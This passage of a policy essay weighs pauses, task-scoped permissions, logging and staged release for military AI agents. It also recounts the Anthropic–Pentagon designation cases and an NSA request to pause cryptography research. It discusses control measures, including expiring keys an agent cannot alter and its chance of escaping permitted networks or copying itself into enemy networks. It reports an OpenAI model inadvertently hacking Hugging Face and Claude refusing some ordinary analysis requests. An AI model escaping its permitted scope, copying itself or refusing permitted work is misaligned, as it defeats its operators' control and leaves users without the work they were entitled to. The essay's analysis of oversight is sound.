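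A ministry could test whether its reviewers are exercising control. In an exercise, it could mix 100 targets it knows to be wrong, such as a barracks that has become a clinic, into the agent's list and count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 80, their true rate of catching errors would probably lie between 71 and 87 percent.

The rate at which reviewers catch errors matters as much as the agent's own accuracy. Suppose the agent proposes a thousand targets a day and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors let 10 wrong targets through, and reviewers who catch 20 percent let 40 through. An exercise that measured this rate would probably overstate it, because people look harder when they know they are being tested. But planting false targets in a live queue would risk a real attack on one of them.

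Several proposals in Washington aim to strengthen human approval of targets. ARI, an American AI policy group, published a letter asking Congress to require that the person approving a target have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment. A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

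The House bill's check helps only if the other source is independent. An officer who consults the same out-of-date database as the agent will also find the building listed as a barracks. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the place would be a better check, though it would take time that the agent was supposed to save.

### Anthropic's refusal

Companies build the most capable models, so a company might seem able to hold back a military use of its own product, as Anthropic tried to do.

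The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises the company's court petition. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The preliminary injunction ruling in the later court case lists several ways Anthropic can enforce such limits, including the model's training, safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that customers must accept.

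Anthropic said it wanted the surveillance limit because large-scale AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy, and the weapons limit because current models were not yet reliable enough to select and engage targets without people. The reliability objection could lapse as models improve, which makes the weapons limit a little like a suspension. But Anthropic would have decided when to lift that limit while also selling the models.

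The Pentagon argued that commanders could not depend on software whose maker decided which lawful missions it would perform. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, cites examples from the court record. Claude had refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation overseas added to officials' doubts.

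On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a company out of defence contracts. He swiftly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to allow "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still in the Pentagon's systems. The department had begun removing it but also required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Anthropic told the court that this requirement contradicted the claim that the company was a security risk. The requirement may also show that the Pentagon could not replace the model quickly.

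### The two court cases

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon was free to change suppliers and, if its concern was the chain of command, "could just stop using Claude". The measures looked to her like punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called her decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August, Lin struck down the designation made under the first law, which defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert government systems.

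The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, saying that it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions".

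Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk for which the law allows blacklisting, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon had a good reason to stop buying Claude if it wanted a model without limits. The two contract terms gave it a weaker reason for the label, because a commander can know from the contract what the software will not do. Refusals of ordinary analysis are more worrying because users cannot easily predict them.

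Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided yet.

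Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to another supplier without holding back the capability, and the company says its designation as a security risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A limit set by suppliers could work only if every company with a good enough model kept to it. If the September ruling stands, any company that did so would risk the same designation.

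### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the government was reportedly the one asking for restraint. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

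The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December announced no pause and did not mention the request. The companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

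That argument is strong if rivals would soon find the same weaknesses on their own. It does not address the fear of theft, because nobody can steal a discovery that has not been made. But a pause would share a flaw with Heyns's moratorium. The companies found the weaknesses by testing what their models could do before release, and if they stopped those tests they would know less about their next models.

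The reported request would also have been hard to turn into a clearly defined pause. The models' skill at cryptography is closely tied to their general mathematical skill, which the labs would presumably keep improving. A natural end point would be when important systems no longer rely on the weak mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, but American and British authorities are aiming for early 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. A pause until early 2031 would last four years.

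VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the United States already halts some models before release, quickly and without new legislation. He approves of the government's approach, but a secret halt has no published rules, so outsiders cannot tell what question it is meant to settle or what would end it.

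### Pausing an agent that proposes targets

A defence ministry can restrict its own agents without a supplier's help or a law. It would have to specify the same four things as for a munition: what it is suspending, which question is open, who will answer it and what will end the suspension. It can specify all four reasonably well for an agent that proposes targets.

- The agent may not add targets to any list that commanders use. It may still retrieve and summarise information about a target that a person has already named.
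- The ministry needs to know how often the agent's proposals are wrong and how many of the wrong ones reviewers catch.
- Testers outside the command that uses the agent measure both rates, and a named official decides whether they are acceptable.
- The halt ends when both rates meet a published limit. It resumes whenever a new version of the model arrives, until the testers have repeated their work.

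Testing can continue during the suspension, because the agent can run alongside human staff while its proposals go only to the testers. If the staff handled 50 potential targets a day, the testers would have 300 cases in six days. Finding out which proposals were right would take much longer, since someone would have to establish what each building really was.

The ministry would be giving up speed in the meantime, which it could afford more easily in peacetime.

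The main way around such a halt would be for an analyst to draw up a target list by asking the agent about forty buildings. Logging would work better than a stricter ban, which would also stop useful questions. The ministry could record every question, every source the agent opened, the version of the model, and how long the officer looked at each proposal before approving it. Investigators could then see whether an officer had approved a target after 20 seconds, and auditors could find analysts who were compiling target lists. The records would help only if someone read them, and the audit of Pentagon AI projects gives reason to doubt that anyone would.

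### Pausing an agent that acts in networks

The sequence fits agents that act in computer networks less well. Suppose a military cyber unit sends one to switch off an enemy's air-defence radars. The agent has to find a way into the network, move from machine to machine and disable the right equipment, and a hospital may share some of the servers.

It is still unclear whether the agent will stay within its limits, and that may depend on what it encounters in a network no tester has seen. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Testers can build a closed copy of a network, but they can include only what they know about. Waiting would therefore reveal less about this agent than about the one that proposes targets, and it would leave defenders without an agent's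 help against attackers who use their own.

A person can't approve every action either. If a task takes 200 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all takes 100 minutes. If only five of the steps change or delete anything, approving just those takes two and a half minutes.

The ministry would do better to grant permissions task by task. A separate system, which the agent cannot alter, would issue keys that work only on named networks and expire when the task ends. If the agent had a one in 10,000 chance of trying to leave the permitted networks at each step, it would try in about 2 percent of 200-step tasks. If the separate system blocked 99 of every 100 attempts, the agent would get out in about one task in 5,000.

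An operator could also stop the agent at once by cancelling its keys, as long as it runs on the unit's own computers. If the agent had copied itself into the enemy's network, cancelling the keys would not stop the copy. The copy would resemble a munition that has lost its link, so the rules should forbid agents from copying themselves into enemy networks.

Staged release suits this agent better than a halt with a single end point. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. A ministry could let its agent work first in a closed copy, then on its own networks, and only later on enemy networks that have no known connection to civilian ones.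 Each stage would produce evidence that waiting would not, as the small field trial did in the invented munition example.

| Measure | Agent that proposes targets | Agent that acts in networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Suits one function: adding targets to a list | Suits use outside test networks, until staged release begins |
| Permissions by task | Reading about named targets allowed, adding targets not | The main safeguard: named networks, keys that expire |
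| Logging | The main check on whether approval means anything | Useful if the agent cannot reach or alter the log |
| Staged release | Exercises, then alongside staff, then live lists | Closed copy, then own networks, then enemy networks |

In wartime a commander would be tempted to grant permissions more freely, just as crews switched Patriot to automatic mode in 1991. But permissions have one advantage over a general halt, because a commander under pressure can open one network for one night and leave the other limits in place.
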